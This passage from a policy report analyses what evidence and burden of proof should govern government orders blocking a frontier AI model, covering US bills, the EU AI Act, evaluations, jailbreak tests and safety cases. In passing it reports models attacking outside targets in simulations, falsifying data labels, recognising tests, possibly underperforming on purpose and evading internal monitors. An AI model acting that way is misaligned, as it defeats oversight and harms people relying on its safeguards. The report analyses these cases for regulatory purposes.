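The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" before making the full finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard first. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing and give the developer the same chance promptly afterward.

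Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on M's developer on May 1. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and asks on May 4. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by June 3. The provisional order then lapses on June 10 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. Without a hearing decision, it would lapse after 45 days, on June 15.

A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer gets no new hearing at renewal, but it can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

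These time limits are largely self-enforcing. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after the hearing is decided. If the Secretary delays past day 45, the provisional order lapses before a final one can be issued, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different. The June letter, by contrast, had no end date, so officials lost nothing by delaying.

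### What is "adequate evidence"?

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence supports the order." The Secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order. The bill makes no exception for classified information, so it requires more disclosure than the D.C. Circuit did in *Ralls*, though the government would probably claim an exception anyway.

The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence." The NRC uses the same phrase for emergency orders, where it means less than a preponderance of the evidence. In government contracting, an agency can suspend a company on adequate evidence while it investigates, but generally needs a preponderance to exclude the company for years. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared the contracting standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The contracting standard requires more than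 an uncorroborated accusation but less than the government must show at a trial. The same court would hear appeals under section 8 and might well read the phrase the same way.

If so, one company's report that it had broken M's safeguards would probably not be enough by itself. If a government laboratory repeated the result, the Secretary would probably have adequate evidence that the safeguards fail. The Secretary would still need evidence connecting that failure to an incident of the size the bill describes, such as a test in which M, without its safeguards, took over a copy of a power company's control system.

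The Secretary's burden of proof is lighter than it looks because the Secretary also decides whether the evidence meets it. A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary chooses the officer and makes the final decision. An official who has announced that M is a catastrophic risk is unlikely to conclude a month later that the evidence was inadequate. The bill also sets no standard of proof for the full finding that a final order requires, so a developer could lose its model for many months without anyone deciding that the risk probably existed.

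### What a court could do

The developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issues a final one, unless it claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It isn't clear whether this exception would cover a developer who accepts that the law is valid but says the Secretary used it to punish criticism, as Anthropic said of the Department of War.

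If a provisional order lapses without a final order, a court may never review it on ordinary grounds. A Secretary with a weak case could block M for most of the 45 days and then drop the matter. In June, Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than half that time. Congress could close this gap by letting a judge consider, within a few days, whether any real evidence supports a provisional order.

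A suit challenging a final order goes to the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The order stays in effect during the suit unless the court suspends it. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. The Secretary must write down the order's factual basis, so the judge will at least have a record to check. This is much more judicial review than Anthropic could have expected under the export-control statute.

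Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could try to avoid Section 8 by giving a different reason, such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence that Commerce cited in June. A developer would reply that the bill covers actions based even "in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk.

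The exclusivity provision protects only frontier models, so an official could still use an "is informed" letter, with no hearing or time limit, to stop a smaller model, such as one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The developer of a smaller model could therefore have much less protection than the developer of a larger one.

### Bills that put the duty on the developer

Under the FRONTIER Act, M stays on the market until the Secretary acts. Other proposals keep M off the market until its developer meets certain requirements, which differ greatly between proposals.

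The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create an Energy Department testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that didn't comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

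The bill contains no safety criteria for models, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it would keep a model off the market until the model met "required safety criteria." The department would test M and give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill doesn't let the department refuse permission because of that report. Even if M helped testers break into every network they tried, a developer that had cooperated could release it the next day. In this report's terms, the bill gives the developer a burden of production but doesn't give anyone a burden of proof.

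Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless called the bill a regulatory scheme in practice, because of its penalties and its duty to supply information. That fairly describes the power to demand materials. The bill sets no limit on the number of requests, so an official who wanted to delay M could keep asking for more, much as an applicant can get stuck answering the NRC's questions. The bill's main purpose was to gather evidence for a later law, and the department would have 360 days to recommend one, including licensing requirements. A June 2026 copy of Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows that the bill had not moved since its referral to committee on September 29, 2025.

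On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone to build or release superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

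The developer would need the approval, so it would presumably have to show that M qualifies, but the department's rules would determine what it had to show. The ban itself covers superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, defines partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If prosecutors charged M's developer with building such a system, they would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, as in any criminal case. The department might therefore be free to refuse M for lack of evidence even though prosecutors could not convict anyone on the same evidence.

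The proof required also depends on how the bill treats warning signs. Roll Call reported that Casar described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive humans. Stan described one characteristic on the list, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign to watch for. If the bill bans the precursors, a single test in which M deceived its users might be enough to keep M off the market, but if they are only warning signs, the test would be a reason to investigate. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in Congress.

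The older proposal in *Certified Safe* (2024) includes an experiment for each safety requirement. This would give the developer something more definite to prove than either bill does, if someone could design the experiments.

### A Senate draft and a voluntary scheme

A third approach would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating such a bill in September, according to a Reuters report recounted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

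The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government would have. A right to sue would protect a developer far more if the government had to prove its case to the judge from scratch than if the judge had to accept any reasonable decision. Who would run the safety tests was also in dispute. If the government ran them, the developer would need access to the results and the test method to challenge a decision effectively.

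The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 requires no proof, because it gives officials no power to block a model. It sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which are "covered frontier models." Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's clause that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

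That clause didn't take away powers the government already had under other laws, and Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later. Two law firms doubted from the start that the scheme would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use them to extract concessions. If a developer agreed to change M during such a review, it would have no decision to appeal, and the government would not have had to prove anything. The National Security Agency runs the benchmarking, so the developer might not know what score had caused concern.

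### The European Commission's powers over one model

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Articles 92 to 94 cover decisions about a single model.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to check whether it complies with the Act, if the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate a "systemic risk" to the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. It therefore doesn't have to rely only on the evidence the developer chooses to share, as a US agency may have to when deciding about M.

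Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate," ask a developer to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern." The Act doesn't repeat this test for a recall, even though a recall is much harsher. The Commission would be unwise to rely on the omission, since EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a court would expect strong evidence for a recall. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

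Article 94 gives developers procedural rights borrowed from EU product safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In an urgent case, it can act immediately but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Unlike an order under section 8, a restriction does not expire automatically.

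The developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts. In *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the EU's highest court allowed the Commission some discretion over complex economic assessments, but said judges must check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it supports the conclusions. If the courts treated technical judgments about AI similarly, the Commission would have to explain why it believed one evaluation of M over a conflicting one.

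The Act also places some of the burden of proof on developers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that create systemic risk, and a developer that wants an exception must offer substantiated arguments.

| Text | What has to be shown | Who has to show it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Adequate evidence for the order, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before a final one | The Secretary | In House committees as of September 2026 |
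| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | That the developer joined the program and supplied what was requested | The developer | In a Senate committee as of June 2026 |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Whatever the new department's rules require for a charter and final approval | The developer | Introduced September 2026 |
| Senate draft | That the model is unsafe, by a standard still under negotiation | Undecided | No text as of mid-September 2026 |
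| June 2 executive order | Nothing, since it gives no power to block | Nobody | In effect |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 to 94 | That a measure is necessary and appropriate, with a serious and substantiated concern for risk-reduction measures | The Commission | In force |

### When is blocking worth it?

Most of the public argument about these bills concerns whether the government or the developer should have the burden of proof, but what has to be proved usually matters more. Under a preponderance standard, the burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced or there is hardly any.

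Suppose that wrongly blocking M would cost $200 million, counting both the developer's losses and those of its customers. Wrongly releasing it would cost $1 billion, roughly the amount of property damage in the FRONTIER Act's definition. Call these costs B and H, and let p be the probability that M will cause the harm. If the government blocks M, the expected cost is (1 − p) × B, because blocking is a mistake only if M is harmless. If M is released, the expected cost is p × H. Blocking is cheaper on average when

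p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H).

With these figures, B / (B + H) is 200 / 1,200, or about 17 percent. If the chance of harm is 25 percent, blocking M costs $150 million on average and releasing it costs $250 million.

Suppose a statute lets the government block M only if it proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that M will cause the harm. The chance of harm is 25 percent, so the government loses and M goes on sale, which is $100 million worse on average than blocking it. Moving the burden to the developer doesn't change the result, because the 75 percent chance that M is harmless is enough for the developer to meet the same standard.

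A better statute would make the legal question whether the chance of harm is at least 17 percent. The government could then win with evidence that puts the chance at 25 percent. The burden of proof would still matter if nobody could tell whether the chance was above or below 17 percent, which may be common for a new kind of model.

The 17 percent figure depends heavily on what a block costs and what it prevents:

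| Situation | B | H | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $200 million | $1 billion | 17 percent |
| The possible disaster is much larger | $200 million | $50 billion | 0.4 percent |
| A 45-day pause is enough to fix the problem | $50 million | $1 billion | 5 percent |
| A rival model would cause 60 percent of the harm anyway | $200 million | $400 million | 33 percent |

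The third row is the best argument for letting the Secretary act provisionally on adequate evidence. A short pause does less harm than a long one, so weaker evidence can justify it. The same reasoning suggests that the standard of evidence should rise as the pause gets longer. The FRONTIER Act requires new findings at each renewal but doesn't raise the standard.

The calculation can also justify leaving M alone when section 8 would allow the Secretary to block it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a reported flaw is real, and a 5 percent chance that a real flaw would lead to a $1 billion incident. The overall chance of the incident is then 1.5 percent, and the expected loss is $15 million, which is too low to justify even the $50 million pause. But the Secretary might persuade a court that 1.5 percent is a material risk. A sensible Secretary would still do a similar calculation before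 deciding whether to block M.

The formula will always be rough, because nobody knows p to within a few percentage points and people disagree about how to compare deaths with lost sales. It also assumes that the government must either block M or release it, when it can often order another test. When p is 25 percent, the better of the two choices still costs $150 million on average. A perfectly accurate test would remove that cost, so it would be worth up to $150 million. Real tests are less accurate, but they also cost much less. The duty to produce evidence therefore matters more than the duty to persuade, because a good test can move p from 25 percent to 2 or 90 percent, and then it hardly matters who has the burden of proof.

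### Who should have to prove it?

The developer is best placed to run that test, as a drug company is with its own drug. If the government has to prove its case without a right to examine the model, a developer can protect M by not testing it for anything embarrassing. A developer that has to show M is safe enough has an incentive to test it, though it will still prefer a test M is likely to pass.

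Developers can reasonably object that nobody can prove the absence of every danger. A strict enough official could refuse every model by naming one more danger to rule out. This objection is strong if developers must prove that M is "safe," but much weaker if they must pass tests that the agency has published.

A heavy burden on developers could also protect the largest companies from competition. A safety file that costs $20 million could ruin a company that spent $30 million on AI development, but it is a minor expense for one that has spent $1 billion, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's category of "large" developers. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, but as training gets cheaper, more of the dangerous models may come from them. It would be better for the government to run the standard tests itself for free, as the Hawley-Blumenthal program might.

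The best reason to give the government the burden of proof is the risk of political abuse. An official who dislikes a developer can easily reject its evidence as incomplete, and a court will find it hard to say the official should have accepted it. An official who has the burden must make a claim about the model, and that claim may turn out to be false. For example, the Department of War's claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during military operations was discredited in the California case.

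But officials can also abuse their power by protecting a friendly company, and placing the burden of proof on the government makes that problem worse. Section 8 says that the Secretary "may" issue an order, and courts rarely force an agency to take enforcement action. If the Secretary ignored strong evidence against M, the people at risk would have no decision to challenge. If a licensing agency approved M on poor evidence, someone with standing might be able to challenge the approval in court.

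These arguments favor dividing the duties between the developer and the government. The law could require the developer to supply M and its test results before release, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does, and then require the government to show a stated level of risk before blocking M, as section 8 comes close to doing. A developer that withheld the materials would lose because it had caused the lack of evidence.

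If the developer has cooperated and the evidence is still too thin to decide, it makes sense to look at what similar models have done. In the invented sample used earlier to test the computing threshold, 75 percent of the models above 10^26 operations were dangerous, compared with 12.5 percent of the rest. If every dangerous model would cause $1 billion in harm, then under the 17 percent threshold the developer should have the burden of proof for models above 10^26 operations and the government should have it for the rest. If only one dangerous model in ten would cause that much harm, the figures would fall to 7.5 percent and about 1 percent, and the government should have the burden for both groups.

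## What evidence about one model would be enough?

An agency can use the record of similar models to help decide who should bear the burden of proof, but it also needs evidence about Model M itself. Different kinds of evidence show different things. If M breaks into a practice network, for example, the test shows that M is capable of it, but not whether criminals could use M to do the same, or whether they could do it just as easily with a competitor's model.

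### Tests of what M can do

A capability evaluation scores a model on a set of tasks, often against human experts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of a model it released in September, includes an evaluation called ExploitBench. The model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and has to turn them into working attacks. Astra got the maximum score, but OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated because Astra could have seen the flaws during training.

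Evaluators can avoid that problem by using unpublished material. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that, to test GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model can't have memorized the answers, but with only 21 of them, a few lucky guesses could change the score substantially.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in creating biological threats. Astra got 63 percent right, below the expert baseline of 80 percent. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. An agency that saw only the 63 percent score might decide that Astra lacked the knowledge, when safety training may have stopped it from answering. M's record should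 therefore include the individual answers as well as the score.

### Tests of M's safeguards

These tests measure how easily someone can get M to help with something forbidden. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker read Astra's answers and adjusted its approach over several turns. OpenAI counted a set of attempts as a success for Astra only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. The company also used attackers that had not been used in Astra's training, because a model may learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on.

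OpenAI ran these tests on Astra without the extra filters that protect the finished product. The results are good evidence of how well the model alone resists misuse, but they probably understate how well the product does. For M, the record has to include which safeguards were on during each test and whether customers will get the same ones.

### Studies of what people do with a model

An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks resembling the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed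 all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group.

The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models because so few people finished. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer result with biology problems solved on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. If so, the computer study may be the better guide to hacking, because the whole attack is digital.

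People in both studies could choose among several companies' models, so the results are mainly about a class of models and would fit best in the record for Rule R. For Order O, the agency would want a study of M.

Developers' own studies are often too small to help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares ten people who used a model called Beam to reconstruct a biological protocol with ten who used a rival, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The difference was not statistically significant, so neither Beam's developer nor an agency could prove much with it.

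The choice of comparison matters too. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people in a virology exercise averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. This is evidence that the newer model helps more, but it doesn't show how people would do without either model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding in advance who counts as a non-expert, what the comparison group can use, and how large an improvement matters. In its study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plans that people wrote with a model's help sometimes got expert-level ratings for their instructions. But the researchers confirmed a material benefit over public tools only for radiological weapons. An agency that saw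 only the ratings could have overestimated the danger in the other three areas.

Someone also has to connect a study's result to actual harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory study found that AI made people five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is only informed opinion, but without some such estimate, an agency can't say how much a study's result matters.

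### Incidents and outside evaluators

Incident reports describe what a model did when the consequences were real. They rarely show how often it happens, because that also depends on how much the model was used. Three break-ins in 10,000 customer uses of M would be a rate 1,000 times higher than three in 10 million. An unreleased model has no public incidents to report.

OpenAI partly solved this problem by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workspaces. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. The replay gives a rate as well as examples, though the rate depends on how realistic the simulation was and what the monitor missed.

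Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to go easy on a model, but they may have little time with it. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. If M's developer cited only the second figure, its opponents could fairly ask whether customers would write such careful instructions.

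### The safety case

A safety case connects all this evidence in a structured argument, which has to show that M is "safe for a given application in a given environment." Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this definition from a British military standard. For misuse, the paper describes an "inability" case, based on evidence that the model can't do enough to be dangerous, and a "control" case, based on safeguards. If M can already complete half of a set of hacking tasks, its developer will probably need a control case.

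*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) addresses the hardest step, which is turning the results of attacks on the safeguards into an estimate of risk. Suppose 500 people a year want to use M to attack a hospital, and skilled testers need about 60 hours to get past its safeguards. The developer assumes that 10 percent of the 500 would keep trying that long, and that its monitoring would stop 80 percent of those who did. That leaves ten people a year. If one in twenty of them would cause serious harm, M would lead to one serious attack every two years.

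If 30 percent of the 500 would keep trying, the estimate rises to three attacks every two years. The testers measured the 60 hours, but the developer guessed how many people would persist, so the agency should question that guess first.

An argument with many necessary steps can be weak even if each step looks strong. If it has five independent steps, each 90 percent likely to be right, the whole argument is only 59 percent likely to be right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a more careful method, Assurance 2.0, to the argument that a model can't do serious harm through cyberattacks.

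An agency can rebut a safety case by showing that one necessary step is wrong. This may be enough to refuse an application when the developer has the burden of proof, but it isn't enough to justify an order when the agency has the burden, because M may be safe even if its developer's argument is flawed.

### Why failing a test proves more than passing one

If M breaks into a practice network under fair conditions, it has the ability to do so. If a second team gets the same result, the first team probably didn't give M hints or misread the logs. One reproducible dangerous result can therefore support denying a license that depends on M lacking that ability or on its safeguards preventing the ability from being used. Gupta and colleagues point out, however, that such a result doesn't show that the model gives non-experts in general a material advantage. The agency needs more evidence if the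 statute requires it to show such an advantage.

Passing shows only that these testers did not get M to do the dangerous thing with the methods and time they had, and another team might succeed soon after.

Passing a test is even weaker evidence if M can tell that it is being tested. Apollo found signs of this in Astra's written reasoning in 41 percent of samples, and in 51 percent at maximum reasoning effort. Partly because of these signs, and partly because Apollo had so little time, it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment. The problem seems to be growing, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

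How much an agency should discount a result depends on what the test measures. A filter outside M works the same way whether or not M recognizes the test. A high score on new hacking tasks is good evidence too, because M can't fake an ability it doesn't have. Whether M recognizes the test matters much more for evidence about how it tends to behave, and for low scores, since a model could do badly on purpose. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

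A failed test can also be weaker evidence if the model recognized it as a test. AISI noted that Astra sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation, so it might attack outsiders only when it has identified them as simulated. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. M's developer therefore can't dismiss a bad result just because M described the situation as a test.

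The developer can partly address this problem by separately analyzing the samples in which M showed no sign of recognizing the test. When OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This method can't rule out recognition that never appears in the model's written reasoning.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers attack M's safeguards n times and never succeed. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting no successes is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

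(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so p is about 3/n.

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so they need about 47,000 trials to reach 1 in 10,000.

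The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Apollo found that Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs of a simulated research task when the prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would do. By the formula, its failure rate with such prompts is probably below 1.5 in 10,000. Without that explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers run the same 300 prompts a hundred times each, they get 30,000 results but learn little about any other prompt.

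A determined user's attacks are not independent trials, because the attacker sees which attempt almost worked, changes it and tries again. Once attackers find a jailbreak, they can reuse it and post it online, so one success may lead to thousands more. The testers' average is a poor guide to how long it will take somebody to find the first jailbreak.

Even if a model rarely fails, an attacker who keeps trying would eventually succeed, without learning anything from earlier attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts to mislead it with malicious instructions hidden in other material. If each attempt were independent, 1,000 of them would give an attacker an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 30,000 attempts would give a 95 percent chance.

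For deliberate misuse, the agency should therefore give less weight to how many automated trials the model passes than to how long skilled people need to break its safeguards, whether the developer notices their attempts, and how quickly the developer fixes the weaknesses they find.

### An invented file on Model M

The following file is invented. Suppose it contains all the agency's evidence about M:

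| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| An outside team's jailbreak | M gave forbidden help in 20 of 40 attempts, and in 12 of them it broke into a copy of a hospital's network |
| A government laboratory's repeat of that test | M gave forbidden help in 14 of 40 attempts, but never broke in |
| An uplift study with 60 beginners | 21 of 30 people with M found a usable flaw, compared with 9 of 30 without it; 4 with M and 3 without it completed a break-in |
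| A rival model, N, already on sale | N completed 55 of 100 standard hacking tasks and M completed 52; nobody has tried the jailbreak on N |

The laboratory reproduced the failure of the safeguards but not the break-in. Luck can't explain the difference, because if M really broke in 30 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no break-ins in 40 attempts would be less than one in a million. Perhaps the outside team gave M hints, or the laboratory gave it worse tools. Until somebody finds out why the results differ, the agency won't know which is closer to what a criminal would get.

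The study also doesn't rule out that M makes successful break-ins much more common. People with M completed break-ins about 1.3 times as often as people without it, but there were so few successes that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from one third to more than five.

### Four decisions on the same file

If the agency is writing Rule R, this file offers useful but minor support. The agency has to find that models of this kind help attackers, and that its threshold and test suit those models. N's similar score helps because it suggests that the ability isn't unique to M. The agency can admit that the two teams disagree and still predict harm, since *Prometheus* allows predictions from imperfect data. A court would find a gap in the agency's reasoning if the agency used one model's file to justify a threshold for the whole industry, or if commenters cited the four break-ins against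 three and the agency didn't answer them.

Now suppose M is unreleased, and the statute requires its developer to show by adequate tests that the safeguards work. The agency should refuse the application. It needs to find only that two teams got past the safeguards and that the developer hasn't shown it fixed the problem. It doesn't have to find that M is dangerous. Even if the developer submitted results from 30,000 automated attacks that all failed, they wouldn't show that this jailbreak had stopped working. The developer would do better to repair the safeguards and invite both teams to try again.

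The refusal would be vulnerable if the agency had licensed N without testing it the same way and couldn't explain why. It would also be vulnerable if the agency made roughly the FDA's mistake in *Vanda*, denying a hearing that the statute provided for even though the developer's experts had given specific reasons to think the "forbidden" help was harmless.

The agency would probably lose if M already had a permit and the agency had to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that M creates a significant risk of a major attack. It would have to show that the safeguards fail, that M then gives attackers help they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and that this help raises the risk to the level in the statute. The evidence in the file proves only the first point. N's score is evidence against the second, and the laboratory's failure to break in is evidence against the third. The study is too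 small to settle either point, which hurts whichever side has the burden of proof.

An agency that revoked the permit anyway might still win in court, because judges usually defer to a reasonable choice between conflicting tests. But the agency would have to explain the laboratory's result, perhaps by showing that the laboratory used outdated tools, and it would have to address N. If the agency did neither, a court would find a gap in its reasoning. If the statute asked only whether M's safeguards work, the same file would probably be enough to revoke the permit.

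An emergency order needs less evidence. Suppose M is on sale, the jailbreak has started to spread online, and the law allows a one-week block on adequate evidence. The agency has to find that the safeguards are failing now and that serious harm could occur before a hearing ends. The laboratory's 14 successes are good evidence that the safeguards are failing. The outside team's 12 break-ins are some evidence that serious harm could occur that soon, and the laboratory has confirmed part of the team's report.

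That probably justifies blocking M's hacking-related functions for a week while the two teams repeat the test together. It doesn't justify a second week unless they break in again or somebody finds other evidence of danger. A court reviewing the order would find no urgency if only the two teams knew the jailbreak and would keep it secret. It might also object if the agency hid the method from the developer or blocked all of M without explaining why a narrower order wouldn't work.

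### Conditions instead of a refusal

Instead of blocking M or releasing it to everyone, the agency may be able to let it out in stages, require monitoring, or order new tests by a certain date. A condition usually costs the developer less than a ban, so by the earlier comparison of costs, the agency can justify one on weaker evidence. But it must show that the condition would reduce the risk it found. Based on the invented file, it could require the developer to repair the safeguards and limit hacking tasks to customers whose identity it has checked. It would have trouble requiring the developer to publish its training data, because that would do nothing to prevent a jailbreak.

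OpenAI has already tried staged access. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it began the model's release in June 2026 with a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. Staged access exposes the safeguards to fewer strangers while the developer improves them. But a first month without incidents doesn't prove that a wider release would be safe, because the trusted partners don't include the criminals who could then get access. If none of 300 vetted hospitals and banks misuses M, the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on the rate of misuse among similar customers, not among the public.

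The agency needs to know what share of attacks the monitor misses. It could start by running the monitor on records of the laboratory's 14 successful jailbreaks. If the monitor caught all 14, its miss rate could still be as high as about 20 percent, so the agency would want many more examples. Some should come from people who know about the monitor and are trying to evade it. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with outside tools, but found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to.

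The agency also needs to know how many false alarms the monitor raises. Suppose customers use M 10 million times a month, 100 of those uses are attacks, and the monitor catches 90 percent of the attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everything else. The monitor would catch 90 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the developer had only two people to check the alarms, the monitoring condition might do little in practice, even if it looked strong in testing.

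Retesting makes sense when the agency can still act on the results. An author at the evaluator METR (2026), who helped run the laboratory study with 153 novices, proposes large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. The proposal assumes the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. If M's developer lets people download the weights, it can't take them back, so the agency should require most of the evidence before release.

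### When the record goes stale

The same METR author counted four new frontier models released during that study. The study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. If an agency required a new study for every model, the results would usually arrive too late.

OpenAI's schedule is just as fast. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on updated models, on October 7. It then published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26 and the GPT-6.2 report on November 17. Even the 58-day hearing schedule suggested earlier would take up most of the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2.

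An agency can't assume that a newer version is at least as safe as the one it tested. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Developers have to update the safety case to reflect such changes, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that they should maintain it throughout a system's life instead of writing it only for the release.

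Different parts of M's record go out of date for different reasons:

| Evidence | What makes it stale | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | The developer retrains M or gives it new tools | Run the tasks again, with some new ones |
| Safeguards test | The developer changes M or its filters, or somebody publishes a new attack | Repeat the known attacks, then give skilled testers time to find others |
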